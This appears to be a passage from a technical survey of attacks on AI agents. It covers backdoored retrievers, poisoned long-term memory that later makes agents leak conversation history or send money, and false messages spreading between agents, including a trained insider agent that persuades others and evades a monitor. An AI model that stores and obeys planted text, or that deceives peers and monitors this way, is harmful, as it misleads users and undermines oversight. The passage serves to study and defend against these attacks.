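On questions that name the contractor, the backdoor works 90% of the time and accuracy falls from 80% to 8%. Over all questions, the planted answer appears 0.55% of the time and accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.6%. A test on 500 random questions would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, roughly eight times the size of that drop. Such a test would include two or three questions with the trigger on average, and about 8% of these tests would include none.

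Common triggers are easier to find. If 10% of Natural Questions queries contained grammar mistakes, the backdoored DPR would return poisoned passages in the top 5 for about 2.4% of queries, compared with 0.5% if none did. A word as frequent as "how" would change the overall average far more, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid using it as a trigger.

A researcher who built the attack knows which queries to put in each group, but an operator usually doesn't. The operator can still report results separately for each name, product or topic that matters to them, with enough queries in each group to detect a change. For grammar mistakes, they can run every test question twice, as written and with errors added, and compare the increase in unrelated passages retrieved with the increase for a retriever they trust.

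## How does poisoned memory affect later sessions?

A poisoned memory, like a backdoor, can go unused for weeks, but any later request that resembles the stored note can activate it without a special trigger. The residents' assistant saved a note from the plumber's forum post, so any later boiler question can bring back the false number, even if the forum's moderators have since deleted the post. If the assistant had only repeated the post in that day's answer, the harm would have ended with the session.

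### From something read to something known

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows poison through agent memory over many sessions, describes the process with two functions. Let $\tau_t$ be the full record of session $t$, $M_t$ the memory after it, and $x_{t+1}$ the user's next request. Then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1}),$$

where $U$ is whatever the memory system does when it writes (extracting facts, summarising, linking notes) and $\rho$ is retrieval. The agent works from $c_{t+1}$ and the new request together.

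The record $\tau_t$ mixes the user's words with everything the agent's tools returned, including the forum thread. If $U$ doesn't record each note's source, a resident's statement and the plumber's end up in the store in the same form. The note might contain only the contractor's new number. In the next session the agent can't tell that a stranger supplied the number, and it has reason to rely on its memory, because that is where it stores information about its users.

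Storing a false claim can also make an agent repeat the same mistake. Suppose an email falsely claims that the user wants every outgoing invoice copied to a particular address. If the agent saves this as a preference, it might leak every later invoice, rather than the single invoice it might have leaked without memory.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory.

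| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's reading of the rule |
| Compaction | The context fills up or the session ends | A summary written by the model |
| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task or recovers from an error | The agent's judgement that the steps are reusable |

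### Six classes of attack on two agents

MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, covers six classes of attack. Explicit command insertion tells the agent outright to store something. Conditional command insertion makes that request depend on a reply the user is likely to give, such as agreeing to a suggestion. Salience-driven compaction repeats a claim until the summariser treats it as important. Policy-conformant fact injection states a falsehood that looks worth saving, as the plumber's post does. False precedent insertion describes a successful past task that never happened. Skill-procedure insertion adds a harmful step to a procedure that the agent saves and reuses.

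MPBench ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, two agents that handle tasks such as email, browsing and running code. Each case plants poisoned text in something the agent reads, inspects the agent's memory, and then opens a new session with a related request. The "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the poison reaches memory, whether or not it affects the later session. The "retrieval success rate" is the share of cases with poisoned memory in which the agent's later behaviour follows the poison. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases in which the poison affected the later session.

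| Attack class | OpenClaw: written × acted on | Hermes: written × acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
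| Skill procedure | not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 50.46%. This is the mean of 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes, so it measures only how often the poison got into memory. The products average about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

Ranking the attack classes only by how often they get into memory would be misleading. On OpenClaw, conditional commands got into memory almost four times as often as explicit ones, but once they were stored, the agent acted on them less than a third as often, so the two classes had about the same overall effect. On Hermes, attacks that look like ordinary content (false facts, precedents and procedures) got into memory 65% of the time on average, compared with 68% for commands and repetition. Once they were stored, the agent acted on them in 46% of cases, compared with 83% for commands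 and repetition. A stored command probably applies to more tasks than a stored fact, which matters only when a task calls for it. Dash and colleagues find the ordinary-looking attacks nearly as effective as commands and repetition, but that is true only of getting into memory.

Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the large gap between them must come from their design. Hermes saves text to memory more readily. It also copies its memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every session), so poisoned text reaches the model without a search. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to call a search tool. The rates could differ with another model or in real use. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers supplied the poisoned text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, which may have made the attacks less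 successful.

### What the attacker has to control

MINJA, an attack from 2025, only requires the attacker to ask the agent questions, whereas AgentPoison required write access to the memory. According to *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker adds text to the queries that leads the agent to produce a harmful record, and shortens this text step by step. The agent stores the exchanges as experience, in records that resemble questions other people will ask. This works only if several users share one memory. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) points out that a personal agent with a single user takes no queries from outsiders. The residents' assistant is shared, so a plumber who lived in the building could try this attack.

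MemoryGraft plants false experiences in the memory of a data-analysis agent, running GPT-4o, that imitates records of its past successes. The agent reads a document containing code and runs it, and the code builds a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on the data. Over 12 ordinary queries, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

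Srivastava and He conclude that the agent's behaviour drifts, but their figures measure only retrieval. The attacker's code also wrote the 100 harmless records, so the test doesn't show how readily the agent would retrieve the poisoned records over memories from normal use. The attack relies on the agent running code from a document, and an attacker who can arrange that could do a lot of damage without altering the memory.

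Seo and colleagues tried to design an attack that puts no instructions in the content the agent reads. The attacker posts ordinary-looking opinions under popular social media posts. He also distributes a skill (an add-on for the agent) that summarises such posts and includes a rule for which comments to remember, written to select his. The agent's later answers favoured the attacker's view in at least 96% of cases on six smaller models. The rate on GPT-5.5 was 91%, although the abstract gives this figure for four tasks and the list of contributions for two. The attacker needs no access to the memory, but he must persuade the user to install his skill.

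### Sleeper memories

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied false memories about the user, such as an invented preference for a brand. They call these sleeper memories because the memories have no effect until a conversation makes them relevant. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant, and reuses one template for many documents and goals.

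The researchers tested 700 combinations of document and goal, 500 meant to change what the assistant says and 200 meant to change how it uses its tools. They tested the later stages separately, by placing false memories directly in the store, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had saved too few of the memories meant to change tool use to give reliable results. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory tool, and how often it followed the memory when the memory was in its context and the request was on a related subject.

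| Model | Saved: speech / action goals | Followed: speech / action goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 42% / 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 54% / 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 69% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 83% / 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 78% / 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 85% / 80% |

Models followed action memories after retrieval at a rate of 60–89%, which the paper's introduction wrongly describes as a retrieval rate. The retrieval rates were 90–98% for related requests and 3–18% for unrelated ones. With all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations for speech goals and 3–66% for action goals. Its success rate for unrelated requests never exceeded 5%.

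A model that resists poisoning at one stage may not resist it at another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved an action memory, but it followed 60% of those the researchers put in its context. GPT-5.4 saved almost everything but followed fewer than half of the speech memories. The surrounding system also affects what gets saved. When a separate memory manager wrote the memories, the save rate for speech goals fell from 99.8% to 75.0% on GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products.

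Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on public web interfaces. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They picked attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so the results show that such attacks also work on real products, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

### One poisoned observation, many later tasks

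The sleeper study tested each later conversation on its own. In practice, an agent keeps working and rewriting its memory, and *MemoryDojo* tests this situation. Its 155 trajectories are each a sequence of 3 to 60 task sessions that share one memory. In 93 of them, all tasks belong to one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversations. The researchers append the poison once, to the result of a tool call, usually in the first session. The attacker's goals are small and easy to check, such as sending a particular email or transferring ten dollars.

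The benchmark's measures use different denominators, which matters when comparing them.

| Measure | Counted over | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Trajectories | After the poisoned session, the memory contains the poison word for word, reworded or in part |
| Retrieval | Later sessions | The retrieved context contains some of the poison |
| Persistence | Later sessions that retrieve poison | The context includes an entry from the poisoned session |
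| Propagation | Later sessions that retrieve poison | The context includes poison that a later session wrote into memory |
| Reach per task | Later sessions | The agent carries out the attacker's goal |
| Reach per trajectory | Trajectories | The agent does so in at least one later session |

Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in session $t$ of trajectory $j$, and 0 otherwise. If trajectory $j$ has $T_j$ sessions and the poison enters in session $t_{0,j}$, then over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of trajectories,

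$$\text{reach per task} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_{j}(T_j - t_{0,j})}, \qquad \text{reach per trajectory} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{j}\mathbb{I}\Big[\sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}\ge 1\Big].$$

Both measures leave out the poisoned session, where the agent can follow the planted text without using its memory. Suppose a tester runs 10 trajectories with 20 later tasks each, and the assistant gives out the plumber's number exactly once in each of 5 trajectories. The reach per trajectory is 50%, but the reach per task is 5 out of 200, or 2.5%.

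The researchers tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They then had another model rewrite the poison to suit each memory system, testing the new versions in a separate environment. The table shows the results on single-domain trajectories before and after this optimisation.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Goal met when retrieved | Reach per task | Reach per trajectory |
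|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

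MemoryDojo does not report how often the attacker's goal occurs in clean runs. In every row, however, the reach per task equals the retrieval rate times the success rate of retrieved poison, so the agent never carried out the goal in a session without retrieved poison. Accidental successes were therefore probably rare.

Optimising the poison by rewriting it increased its influence on later tasks in both Graphiti and Mem0, but reduced its success within the poisoned session. That success rate fell from 23.1% to 4.3% on Graphiti and from 21.0% to 9.7% on Mem0. A test that stopped after the poisoned session would have missed most of the effect of optimisation and made the rewritten poison look weaker.

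### Why stored poison often goes unused

Four of the five systems stored some version of the poison in nearly every trajectory, but before optimisation the poison's reach per task in these four ranged from 7.8% to 21.0%. Much of this difference comes from what each system returns after a search. A-MEM stores each session as a note and returns much of the original text. Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the full session it came from, so the poison can get into the context even if the search doesn't match it. Graphiti also stores whole sessions, but its searches return short facts about how things are related. In one inspected banking trajectory, the stored session contained the poison word for word, but the retrieved facts did not include it. Mem0 loses more of the poison when it stores a session, because it saves only the facts that a model extracts.

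Retrieved poison still has to influence the agent, and before optimisation it succeeded less than a quarter of the time. Optimisation helped most at this stage. On Letta, it raised the retrieval rate by about 7 points, and the success rate once poison was retrieved from 23.6% to 64.1%.

Letta also has a core memory that it supplies in every session, whatever the request. In one trajectory, the planted instruction was still there at the start of session 20. This probably explains why Letta's reach per task (46.3%) is so close to its reach per trajectory (50.5%). The poison failed completely in about half the trajectories and affected most later tasks in the rest. On A-MEM, it affected more trajectories but a smaller share of the tasks in each.

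An agent that retrieves and follows a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, which looks like a precedent when a later session retrieves it. Among sessions that retrieved poison, 18–40% included such records before optimisation and 37–63% did afterwards. Deleting only the original entry would leave these records in place.

The choice of model can reverse the ranking of memory systems. With Luna, an optimised poison tuned on that model reached 46.3% of tasks on Letta and 29.8% on Memora. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same poison reached 4.9% on Letta and 48.7% on Memora. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the poison in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15.1% of them. The poison reached the smallest share of tasks on Graphiti with all four models tested.

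### After 50 ordinary conversations

In the tests described so far, the memory was empty when the poison arrived, so the poison had little competition. Real assistants usually have months of notes. To imitate this, the researchers filled each memory with 38 to 62 recorded conversations, about 500 messages on average, before starting the mixed-domain tasks. The table compares trajectories on the same tasks with and without this history.

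| Memory system | Retrieval | Reach per task | Reach per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0.0% | 37.9% → 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

Reach per task is lower here than on single-domain trajectories, even without the history, because most tasks fall outside the domain that the poison targets. Letta's reach was 38.1% on tasks in that domain and 6.4% on other tasks, although it retrieved the poison almost equally often for both.

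The history hardly affected whether the poison was inserted into memory, but it mainly crowded the poison out of later search results. On A-MEM and Memora, retrieval dropped by about 30 points, though the agent followed the poison about as often as before when it was retrieved (roughly 12% of the time). The attack weakened more on Letta because its advantage there had come from core memory. The researchers suggest that existing notes influence what Letta promotes to the core, so the poison mostly stayed outside it and could be retrieved only through ordinary searches, alongside other notes. In the few sessions that still retrieved the poison, the agent never acted on it.

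In Memora, the poison affected only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of trajectories had at least one affected task. The trajectories average about 21 later sessions, so an affected trajectory had two or three successful attacks on average. Both measures of reach are needed because the trajectory figure is relevant to an attacker who wants a single bank transfer, while the task figure is relevant to a brand that wants to be recommended every time.

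A full memory is not a dependable defence. The researchers optimised the poison in trial runs that all began with an empty memory, so an attacker who tuned it against a full one might do better. A smaller change in timing also had mixed results. When the researchers planted the optimised poison halfway through single-domain trajectories instead of at the start, reach per task fell from 46.3% to 6.7% on Letta but rose from 21.0% to 25.0% on Mem0.

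### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

Reports of memory poisoning in commercial systems include both demonstrations and attempts on real users. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a demonstration. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, which can summarise each session and add the summary to the agent's instructions in later ones. They had the assistant read a web page with hidden text that made the summariser include the attacker's instructions in its summary. The assistant's visible reply looked normal, but in later sessions it sent the user's conversation history to a server the researchers controlled.

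Dash and colleagues list this among real-world incidents, but the attacker and the victim were researchers, and they had left Bedrock's optional protections against prompt attacks switched off. Amazon replied that switching them on protects effectively against the attack. Unit 42 agrees that the platform has no specific flaw and describes the problem as a general weakness of agents that read untrusted text.

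Microsoft (2026) found real attempts to poison assistants' memory, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with an AI assistant. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, and in these cases the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses promoting themselves, some in health and finance. Free tools for making such buttons were already available.

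These attempts use the explicit-instruction channel, but unlike the attacks in MPBench, they let the attacker write in the user's name. When the user clicks, the attacker's text arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant that treats only outside documents as untrusted would accept it.

Microsoft counted the prompts but not the memories they altered, so it is unknown how many users' assistants saved one of these requests or how many users received a different recommendation because of it. Its report illustrates the method with a saved memory that lists a fictional website as a trusted source. The effect of the real prompts varied between assistants and over time, and in its own Copilot, Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier.

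## How does false information spread between agents?

The booking agent in the earlier example gets the plumber's number only from the lookup agent's message, so it can judge the number by little except who sent it. If it trusts the lookup agent, it may act on a claim that it would have questioned on a web page. (Agents can also pass poison to each other through a memory they share, which works like the memory attacks described earlier.)

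### A compromised agent or an altered message

Most tests of the peer channel use one of two threat models. In one, an agent inside the system works for the attacker and sends false messages. The plumber might supply an agent that joins the residents' search for a contractor, or rewrite the instructions of an agent already there. In the other, all the agents are honest, and an outsider alters messages between them. The plumber might change the phone number in the lookup agent's message on its way to the booking agent.

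A compromised agent takes part in the whole discussion, so it can answer objections, and it often has a vote. An outsider who alters messages in transit has no vote and may reach only one agent's messages, but the altered text arrives under an honest agent's name. Digital signatures would expose most changes made in transit, but they would not stop a compromised agent, which can sign its false messages correctly.

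An honest agent that has read a poisoned page sends false messages too, but it can change its mind when the others object.

### The first attacks

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, put a compromised agent into debates. In a debate, several agents answer the same question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and the system takes the majority answer. The researchers ran three-round debates between three agents on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. They gave one agent a wrong answer and told it to convince the other two. The majority answer's accuracy was generally 10 to almost 40 points lower than in debates without an adversary.

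Persuasion need not explain all of that drop, because the adversary's own answer counts in the vote and it needs only one ally to win. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore also measured how often the other agents agreed with the adversary. With GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 29.6 points between the first round and the last, and agreement rose by 27.5 points. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 6 points even though agreement fell by 10 points.

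In *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, Lee and Tiwari studied planted instructions that copy themselves. An agent that follows such an instruction repeats it in its own messages, so the instruction can reach agents that never read the original source. Lee and Tiwari tested how far the instructions spread and whether an attacker could use them for goals such as data theft.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an outside attacker who reads the messages sent to one agent and manipulates what that agent receives, but doesn't know how the agents are connected or which models they use. The attacker tries to cause either a refusal or a chosen output. For biology questions, the chosen output was the answer letter moved four places along the alphabet (B becomes F). For programming tasks, it was an extra function that scans the user's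 files. The table gives success rates for agents running GPT-4o in AutoGen, a common framework for building multi-agent systems.

| Who talks to whom | Changed letter, biology | Extra function, HumanEval | Refusal, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent to the next | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree: lower agents report upwards | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete: everyone to everyone | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
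| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

The chain looks weakest on the biology questions, but the agent's position matters as much as the arrangement. When He and colleagues intercepted messages to the third speaker instead of the second in the complete arrangement, the attack's success rate rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company, the attack never worked through the chief executive or the product officer, but it worked in 45–69% of cases through the technology officer or the programmer, who take part in the coding.

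These figures mostly measure whether agents follow instructions. An agent can shift a letter or add a function without believing anything false, so the figures are weak evidence about how false claims spread.

### How one message can change two votes

Suppose three honest agents vote on whether to call the building's contractor or the rival plumber. Each agent's belief is the probability it gives to the rival being the right choice, and it votes for him if that probability exceeds 50%. The rival alters one message to the records agent, which triples that agent's odds in his favour. In the next round, the other two agents see its new vote, and their odds double. These numbers are invented.

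| Agent | Belief at the start | After the altered message | After seeing the new vote | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki agent | 10% | 10% | 18% | Contractor |
| Records agent | 40% | 67% | 67% | Rival |
| Booking agent | 40% | 40% | 57% | Rival |

The records agent starts at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Tripling those odds gives 2 to 1, or 67%. The booking agent starts at the same odds, and doubling them gives 4 to 3, or 57%. The result changes from 3–0 for the contractor to 2–1 for the rival, although the booking agent never saw the altered message.

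If the booking agent instead starts at 30%, the same events raise its belief to only 46%, so it does not change its vote and the contractor wins 2–1. Average belief in the rival rises by about 17 points in both cases (from 30% to 47%, and from 27% to 44%), but the decision changes only in the first. If switching contractors required all three votes, the decision would not change in either case.

A tester could also count infected agents, meaning those whose messages repeat the false claim. That count would include the wiki agent if it quoted the plumber's number to reject it, and would miss the booking agent if it changed its vote without mentioning the number. Infection counts measure how widely the text spread, beliefs show how close the agents came to switching, and final decisions also depend on the rule that combines the votes. An operator cares most about the decision, but the decision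 rate alone doesn't show whether a group was never in doubt or was one vote away from a different decision.

### Does debate absorb or amplify an attack?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, compared debates with a single agent under the same attack. Their measure is the amplification factor,

$$\text{AF} = \frac{\text{rate of harm in the debate}}{\text{rate of harm with a single agent}}.$$

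A value below 1 means the debate weakens the attack, and a value above 1 means the debate amplifies it. In the standard set-up, five GPT-4o agents answer separately and then revise once. A sixth agent, the orchestrator, hands out the task, reads the five responses and gives the final answer. Only the orchestrator can change files or send money. The benchmark has 3,958 test cases in six families of attack.

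| Family | Where the attacker's text enters |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The task that every agent receives |
| Indirect prompt injection | A file, email or other resource that agents read |
| RAG poisoning | The document collections of three of the five agents |
| Tool hijacking | The description of a tool |
| Coordinated malicious agents | The instructions of one to three agents |
| Compromised orchestrator | The orchestrator's instructions |

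Liu and colleagues calculate amplification factors for the first four attack families, which also work on a single agent. Debate reduced the damage to answers. RAG poisoning turned 60% of the debate's right answers into wrong ones, for a factor of 0.74, which implies about 82% for a single agent. But two of the five debaters had clean documents, while the single agent had only the poisoned collection. In one published example, three agents named the wrong Nobel laureate and two named the right one. No agent changed its answer during the debate, and the orchestrator chose the right name because the evidence for it was better. The clean documents may therefore explain more of the reduction than the discussion does.

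Debate usually amplified unauthorised actions, which the researchers count whenever a run reads or writes anything that the task doesn't permit. When a planted instruction in a workspace file asked for a forbidden read, 96.4% of debates contained an unauthorised action, 1.93 times the rate for a single agent. That implies a single-agent rate of about 50%. Five agents that each had a 50% chance of obeying, independently of each other, would produce at least one violation in

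$$1-(1-0.5)^5 \approx 97\%$$

of runs. The agents aren't really independent, but amplification of this size doesn't require any of them to influence another.

Influence between agents is clearer in one banking case. The user asked only for a change of address, but planted text contained an instruction to read an unrelated bill, which contained a payment instruction. Two of the five agents recommended paying the bill. After one round of debate, all five recommended payment, and the orchestrator sent the money. The single agent read the same two files and changed only the address.

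Several of the factors are unreliable. Some are infinite because the single agent made no unauthorised calls. In at least two debates under attack, the violation was that the orchestrator saved its analysis or answer to a file without being asked, and the measure doesn't subtract violations that also occur in clean runs. Liu and colleagues dismiss two factors as noise because each is based on at most two tasks per side. The published percentages imply that four other factors below 1 are based on a single changed answer in the debate.

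Coordinated attacks can change the final answer without persuading many honest agents. When three of the five agents pushed the same wrong answer, the final answer changed from right to wrong on 28.3% of questions, or about 15 of 53. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The wrong answer could often win without any honest agent adopting it, because three of the five reports already agreed. In one such debate, about the highest-grossing film, both honest agents moved from the right answer to an uncertain one, and the orchestrator cited the majority.

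When the three agents each chose their own wrong answer, the rate was 11.3%. When they sent different answers to different agents, it was 5.7%, but 74% of those runs contained an unauthorised action, the highest share of the three strategies. Newer models resisted the shared wrong answer much better. The rate fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% (about two questions) with GPT-6 Astra. A compromised orchestrator succeeded every time, as expected, because it writes the final answer.

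### The same system on different tasks

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by where they enter and what they aim to do. The attacker can tamper with an agent's inputs, with its profile (which makes it a compromised agent) or with a message in transit, so the benchmark covers both threat models. The aim can be to make the system do something the user didn't ask for (hijacking), fail at the task (disruption) or reveal confidential information (exfiltration). The benchmark has 1,356 cases for six existing systems, with one malicious agent at a time.

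The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini for the five systems tested on both maths and programming tasks, with the maths rate first. The second column shows how many programming tasks each system solved without an attack.

| System | Code solved, no attack | Hijacking | Disruption | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 14% | 7% / 20% | 37% / 59% | 23% / 26% |
| AutoGen | 51% | 19% / 81% | 53% / 91% | 48% / 78% |
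| AgentVerse | 58% | 27% / 48% | 55% / 46% | 41% / 80% |
| Self Consistency | 53% | 28% / 95% | 75% / 77% | 44% / 80% |
| LLM Debate | 54% | 17% / 100% | 65% / 87% | 57% / 80% |

The same debate system resisted most hijacking on maths but none on programming, so a single robustness score for a system would mean little. An and colleagues suggest that extra instructions are easier to hide in code because it is long, complex and executable.

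CAMEL has the lowest rates in most columns, but it also solves few tasks. The 0.0% hijacking rate that An and colleagues cite for it applies only to medical questions, and it answered just 7% of those correctly without an attack. Its rates may be low because it rarely finishes any task, including the attacker's.

How well a system resists attack depends on the agents' roles as well as the connections between them. An and colleagues ran an older attack, CORBA, on several arrangements of agents and varied the agents' roles. Within a single arrangement, the attack succeeded almost every time with one set of roles and rarely with another. The high rates for chains in the interception study may therefore be partly due to the roles in those chains.

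To measure spread, An and colleagues compromise each agent in turn and weight its success rate by its distance from the final response. If $L_i$ is the smallest number of steps from agent $i$ to that response, the propagation vulnerability index is

$$\text{PVI} = \sum_i \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}\,\text{ASR}_i.$$

In an invented example, attacks from three agents at distances 3, 2 and 1 succeed 20%, 50% and 90% of the time. The plain average is 53%, but the index is 42% because the attack works best from the agent nearest the end. With the rates reversed, the average stays the same and the index rises to 65%. A high index means that false information can travel a long way and still affect the result. The index is based only on final responses, so it doesn't measure how many agents accepted the information on the way.

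An and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini resisted better than the larger GPT-4o, and concluded that a more capable model doesn't guarantee a more robust system. All three models they tested date from 2024. The GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra results in MADBench suggest that more capable models are more robust, at least against a group of agents that repeat one wrong answer.

### Corrupting one link at a time

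Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) present *MESA*, a method for ranking the links between agents by importance. To test the rankings, they run each task cleanly, then repeat it with the messages on one link replaced by plausible false information. Every other agent behaves normally and may ignore the falsehood, correct it or pass it on. An attack succeeds if a task that came out right in the clean run now comes out wrong.

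The experiments cover eight arrangements of agents, five open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters and three kinds of work. In customer service, where each agent sees different records, corrupting one link succeeded about 35% of the time on average in a chain and 10% in a mesh, where every agent talks to every other. In debates, the average was 7%. Debaters all have the question and can check a claim, but a supervisor in customer service may have no other source for what the database agent reports.

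In customer service, the most damaging fifth of the links accounted for 59% of successful attacks. This somewhat overstates the concentration, because the researchers picked those links by their observed success rates, and with only 20 tasks some links would come out on top by luck. The researchers' ranking of links avoids this problem because it uses no attack results, only the layout of the network and clean runs in which they remove a link or blank out its messages. The top tenth of links in this ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random tenth and 39.6% for the best possible tenth.

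The most damaging links are also the hardest for an outsider to reach. Attacks on internal links in a ring succeeded about 70% of the time, but they require intercepting a message or compromising an internal agent. Attacks on messages from the agents that handle customers' text or customer-controlled records succeeded 5–18% of the time.

MESA leaves blocking bad messages to separate defences, such as SentinelNet and MAPLE-Guard. Li, Domico and colleagues prevented 32.2% of attacks with one detector on the top-ranked fifth of links, nearly as many as with the detector on every link (34.0%). A fixed choice of links is easy to evade. In a test with two protected links and three corrupted ones, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker targeted the top-ranked links and 58.3% of the time when the attacker knew which links to avoid.

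### An insider trained to persuade

The compromised agents in these benchmarks follow written instructions. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead trained a compromised agent to persuade. This insider debates three honest agents, and its vote doesn't count, so it can win only by changing their answers.

The training uses a measure of belief. If $P_i^t(y^\dagger)$ is the probability that honest agent $i$ gives the insider's wrong answer $y^\dagger$ in round $t$, the group's belief is

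$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i^t(y^\dagger).$$

The insider earns a reward when $\Phi$ rises from one round to the next, and another if the honest majority ends on the wrong answer. Like the average in the vote example, $\Phi$ can show progress before any vote changes. Ju and colleagues use $\Phi$ to train the insider and judge the attack by the agents' final answers. The table gives their results on 400 hard multiple-choice questions, with honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B. P-RL, the strongest earlier attack they tested, is also a trained persuader.

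| Attack | Honest agents correct | Honest majority correct | Monitor identifies the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 69.1% | – |
| P-RL | 42.8% | 46.3% | 58.7% |
| Trained insider | 25.4% | 25.6% | 13.0% |

The monitor is a language model that reads the transcript and tries to name the insider. It accused an agent in 20.5% of debates where there was no attack. In 68.5% of debates with the trained insider, the honest majority chose the wrong answer and the monitor failed to identify the insider.

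Three defences that filter or weigh incoming messages raised the honest agents' accuracy under attack to only 32–46%. Retraining the honest agents on recorded attacks raised accuracy to 68.8%, but Ju and colleagues did not let the insider adapt to the retrained agents.

Some conditions favour the attacker, an insider that has both the honest agents' instructions and transcripts of earlier debates. One of the three honest agents has a profile that makes it suggestible, and none of them has documents to check a claim against.

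In MADBench, by contrast, hardly any honest agents switched to a wrong answer, even when three compromised agents opposed them. That test used a different model, only one round of debate and questions with documents to search, and any of these differences could have helped the honest agents resist. The quality of the arguments probably also matters a great deal. When Ju and colleagues had the same small model play the insider, but without training it or letting it choose among several drafts, the honest agents' accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 61.0%. A low switching rate against a scripted agent is therefore weak evidence that a group would resist a trained one.

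## Where do defences act, and what can they guarantee?

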